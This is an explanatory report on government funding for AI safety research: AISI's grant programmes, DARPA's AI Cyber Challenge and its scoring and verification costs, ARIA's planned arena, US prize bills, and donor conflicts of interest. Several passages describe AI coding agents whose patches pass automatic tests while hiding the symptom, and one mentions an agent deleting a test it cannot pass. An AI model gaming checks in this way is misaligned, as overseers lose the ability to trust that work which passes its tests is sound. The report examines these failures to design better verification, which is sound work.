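According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, the Challenge Fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers submit reports on their milestones. Although these payments follow the work, they don't depend on its findings, so a team that did the work can still collect its grant if its experiment finds nothing. AISI bears the risk of failure, and the grantee only has to cover its costs until the money arrives.

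The UK government gave the Challenge Fund £5 million, enough for 25 grants of the largest size or 100 of the smallest. AISI aimed to decide on applications within about ten weeks. It also asked for research that would not happen without its money, the kind of rule Paul Christiano had opposed for the AI Alignment Prize.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began its main alignment programme in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 new partners had brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each.

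The grants went to people from many fields. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A group of economists is studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. Two Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. A prize would suit few of these projects, because nobody could have written a test for success in advance.

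Grantees can also get computing resources, and Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) puts the cloud credits at £5 million. AISI offers each project a researcher to discuss ideas with. If that took half a day a month per project, 60 projects would need about one and a half full-time researchers. That is a small share of AISI's technical staff of over 100, and the discussions help it judge early which results to trust.

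It is too early to judge the research, because the first grants are less than a year old and AISI does not appear to have published an overall account of what they have produced. AISI had said it would open another round in the summer of 2026. It later said on its page *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers waiting for the second round lost far less than entrants to a cancelled prize would have.

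The government has since announced another £120 million for AISI to spend on testing, research and technical standards, and a £25 million challenge fund for cyber security (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) also lists £15 million for an "AI challenge prize". It is not yet clear whether that prize will cover alignment.

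### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge is the closest a government has come to paying for AI safety work based on performance. DARPA wanted software that could find and fix security flaws in widely used programs without human help. DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million. The three prizes in the final totaled $8.5 million, so most of the money was for earlier stages.

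Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final, where their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each finalist had $85,000 in cloud computing and $50,000 in model credits, so good teams did not need much money of their own. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the contest in *SoK*. Several of them helped to run it or competed in it.

The organisers hid 63 flaws in real programs. They wrote most of the flaws themselves, basing them on old ones, so that no model could have memorised the answers. A team proved it had found a flaw by submitting an input that made the program crash or misbehave, which a computer could confirm by running the program on that input. To test a patch, the organisers checked that such inputs no longer made the program crash or misbehave and that it still worked as intended.

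In the semifinal, a team could get credit for a patch only if it had also found an input that triggered the flaw. The final dropped this rule and tested each patch against every team's inputs. Adding entrants therefore made the tests more thorough and took almost no expert time.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A working patch | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on a bug report that may be false | 0.5 to 1 |
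| A bundle linking the evidence about one flaw | Up to 7, or as low as −7 if a link is wrong |

The points reflect how much of a software developer's time each submission would save or waste. Slow answers earned as little as half as much as immediate ones. The organisers also reduced a team's score on each project if many of its submissions were wrong. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, but it lost 6% at 50% accuracy and 13% at 40%. This formula fits those figures, with *a* as the share of submissions that were correct:

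multiplier = 1 − (1 − *a*)⁴

A team with 20% accuracy would lose 41% of its points. The rule allows some guessing but heavily penalizes submitting many bad answers. The penalty moved Theori, a security company, from second place to third, which cost it $1.5 million.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports a large improvement over the year between the two rounds:

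| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws found in the final, 12 of which were patched. This is the best evidence that skill at finding planted flaws carries over to real ones.

DARPA also reports a cost of about $152 per task, which makes the systems look cheaper than they were. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams spent $359,000 on computing and models in the final. At $152 each, that would pay for about 2,360 successful submissions, but the seven teams could have made at most 1,414 on the planted flaws without repeating themselves. The $152 figure therefore probably counts duplicates. One team sent more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw. The teams found 54 different planted flaws,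 so they spent about $6,600 per flaw, not counting prizes or two years of development.

### What the automatic tests missed

In their own experiment after the contest, Zhang and colleagues gave two AI coding agents an input that triggered each flaw and asked them to write patches. One agent's patches passed every automatic test for 53 flaws, but experts rejected the patches for 20 of those flaws (38%). The other agent's patches passed for 57 flaws, and experts rejected 26 (46%).

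Some of these patches hid the symptom instead of fixing the cause. For example, when a program was stuck in an endless loop, an agent might limit how many times the loop could run. Another patch stopped an image program from crashing but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours.

This experiment is one of the few to report both production and verification costs. The model fees were $120 for one agent and $222 for the other. Checking each agent's patches by hand took a person-week, which would cost $6,000 at $150 an hour. That is 50 times the first agent's fees and 27 times the second's. Verification cost far more than production even though software security has some of the best automatic tests of any field.

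Finalists that checked their patches more carefully did better. The winning team and the runner-up tested their patches against several inputs or had a model criticise them before submitting. About 16% of the winner's patches were wrong, and 21% of the runner-up's. The accuracy penalty gave both teams a reason to use their own computing for these checks, which saved the judges work.

The contest also tested whether AI could recognise false bug reports, which overwhelmed curl's maintainers. The organisers sent out 13 reports, five of them false. Among the systems that judged all 13, the most accurate got ten right. The winning system accepted two of the false ones. Thirteen reports are too few to estimate accuracy precisely, but a maintainer could not have relied on either system alone.

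The final ranking is less useful for judging which methods work best. One very large program needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably disabled two of the leading systems. Another finalist's system ran out of memory early and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues think a team could have finished in the top three by running standard techniques reliably. A funder who wants to compare methods should therefore score each method separately under the same conditions, as well as ranking complete systems.

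### What happened to the tools

DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems as open-source software. It then offered another $1.4 million to teams that used them on important real programs. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000. That is $10,000 per flaw, about eight times curl's average reward, although DARPA was also paying teams to produce fixes and work with the maintainers.

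The teams had to adapt their systems because maintainers needed clear reports, not the raw data that a scoring program could read. Operators of critical infrastructure were slow to adopt the tools, and Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five operators. Some thought their own security staff were enough, and others could not get permission. The largest success so far is a project with the US health department, in which the runner-up, Trail of Bits, has helped fix many flaws in medical devices.

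The follow-on prize was a good use of money because it paid for adoption separately. An alignment prize could do the same by withholding half the money until a developer uses the winning method.

### What an alignment contest would lack

DARPA could rely on decades of earlier work on software security, which gave its organisers thousands of past flaws to imitate and tools that detect many kinds of crash. They could also use each program's own tests to check that a patch had not broken it. When a team found a real flaw, the program's maintainers could confirm it.

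Alignment has weaker versions of all of these. No general tool can detect that a model has deceived someone. Researchers have fewer natural examples to copy, so they have more trouble judging whether a planted flaw is realistic. Repairs are also harder to inspect, because a software patch may change one line of code, while retraining a model can change billions of parameters. A repaired model that behaves well on every known prompt might still misbehave on a slightly different one.

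Pooling the tests could work for alignment too. Each team would submit a repaired model and a set of prompts that make the original model misbehave. The organiser would try every team's prompts on every repaired model. This method suits failures that a program can recognise, such as an agent that deletes a test it cannot pass. Experts could study a random sample of the repaired models that passed, to estimate how many had only hidden the problem.

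### What a government can add

A government can often get access to models that outside researchers cannot. AISI tests the most powerful models before their release (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). With the developers' agreement, AISI could score prize entries on a model that no entrant had seen. The Inverse Scaling Prize did this with private models from two companies, but a private funder has to negotiate such access for each contest.

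Governments can also build secure places for risky tests. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is planning an arena in which AI agents will run small businesses, make payments and operate machines. Some teams will try to run successful businesses, and others will earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes a prize pool of several million pounds (pull funding) alongside separate funding for tools and basic research (push funding). ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) says that anyone in the world will be able to compete.

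Regulation may be the government's most valuable power, because it can create lasting demand, which a purchase commitment cannot. If a law required AI developers to pass an independent audit before releasing a model, better auditing methods would have customers long after the prize money ran out. The government would have to be confident in the methods, because a mistake would affect every developer.

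These advantages come with delays. The AI Cyber Challenge took two years and involved more than 100 organisations. Vulnerability research was still hard enough in 2025 for the final to be useful, but an alignment benchmark might be obsolete before a contest of that length ended. Smaller government programmes can move faster. In March 2026, ARIA advertised for a partner to build its arena, which it hoped to open by September.

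Political priorities can also change between rounds, and a new minister may not want to continue a predecessor's prize. Expert staff have limited time, and the same people have to test new models. If AISI had spent two hours on each of the 800 applications to the Alignment Project, it would have needed 1,600 hours before the detailed reviews began. An open contest for agent-written research could attract many more entries.

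### American prize law

The Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980, as later amended, already lets American agencies run prize competitions and accept outside money for them. An agency generally cannot announce a cash prize under this law until Congress has provided the money or a donor has committed it in writing, so entrants get some of the protection that escrow would give them.

Agencies need money and a reason to choose AI safety over other topics. The AI Grand Challenges Act, introduced in February 2026, would direct the National Science Foundation to set up a prize programme within a year. It would set a minimum of $1 million per prize (Office of Senator Cory Booker, *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*, 2026), and prizes could exceed $50 million (PolicyRisk, *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*).

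The bill lists AI safety and transparency as possible topics, alongside health, energy, farming and many others, but it guarantees a prize only for cancer. It provides no money, according to congress.wiki's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*, so Congress would have to fund the programme separately.

One useful provision would require the foundation to publish its measures of success and its validation method for each prize. The foundation would then have to consider verification before announcing the prize amount, but the requirement might also push the programme towards problems that are easy to score.

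The bill's prospects look poor. FedScoop reports that an earlier version, introduced in 2024, failed to advance. The House version was still in committee in September 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A newer bill is closer to alignment. San Angelo LIVE!'s *Pfluger Introduces Bill to Make AI More Transparent and Attack-Resistant* (2026) describes Representative August Pfluger's proposal that the Department of Homeland Security run prize competitions for AI transparency and resistance to attack. Resistance would be easier to score because organisers can measure how often attacks succeed, whereas they would first need a definition of transparency that experts accept. Pfluger introduced the bill at the end of September, so it faces the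 same deadline.

### When AI companies help pay

OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, enough for 12 grants of average size. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners. These companies build or sell the systems that the researchers study, and some of the research could show that their products are unsafe.

A company can influence the results without interfering openly. Researchers may avoid embarrassing a funder they hope will pay again. Free credits can also steer them towards the donor's models. AISI has another reason to be cautious, because it needs the same companies to cooperate so it can test their unreleased models.

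Personal ties add to the problem. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, among the project's advisers. Bengio is another adviser, and LawZero received one of the grants. There is no evidence that either influenced a decision improperly, and few senior experts in this small field lack such ties.

AISI has some safeguards. It leads the project itself, the money comes from many partners, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. But when it announced the grants, it did not say whether advisers step aside from decisions that affect their own organisations. It could easily publish a rule on this. It could also guarantee that grantees may publish without a donor's approval, and ask companies to commit their money for several years so that they cannot withdraw it after an unwelcome result.

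American law has stricter written rules on conflicts of interest. Judges in a federal prize competition may not have a financial interest in an entrant. Under the AI Grand Challenges Act, the National Science Foundation could accept outside money but could not let it affect who wins, according to BillTrack50.

Automatic scoring makes it harder for donors to influence the outcome. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the AI Cyber Challenge $350,000 in model credits, but a published formula determined the scores. The donors also had little at stake in the results, since the contest was about finding flaws in other people's software. In an alignment contest, donors could benefit from a target that their own models already meet. The people who choose the target therefore need to be at least as independent of the donors as the judges are.
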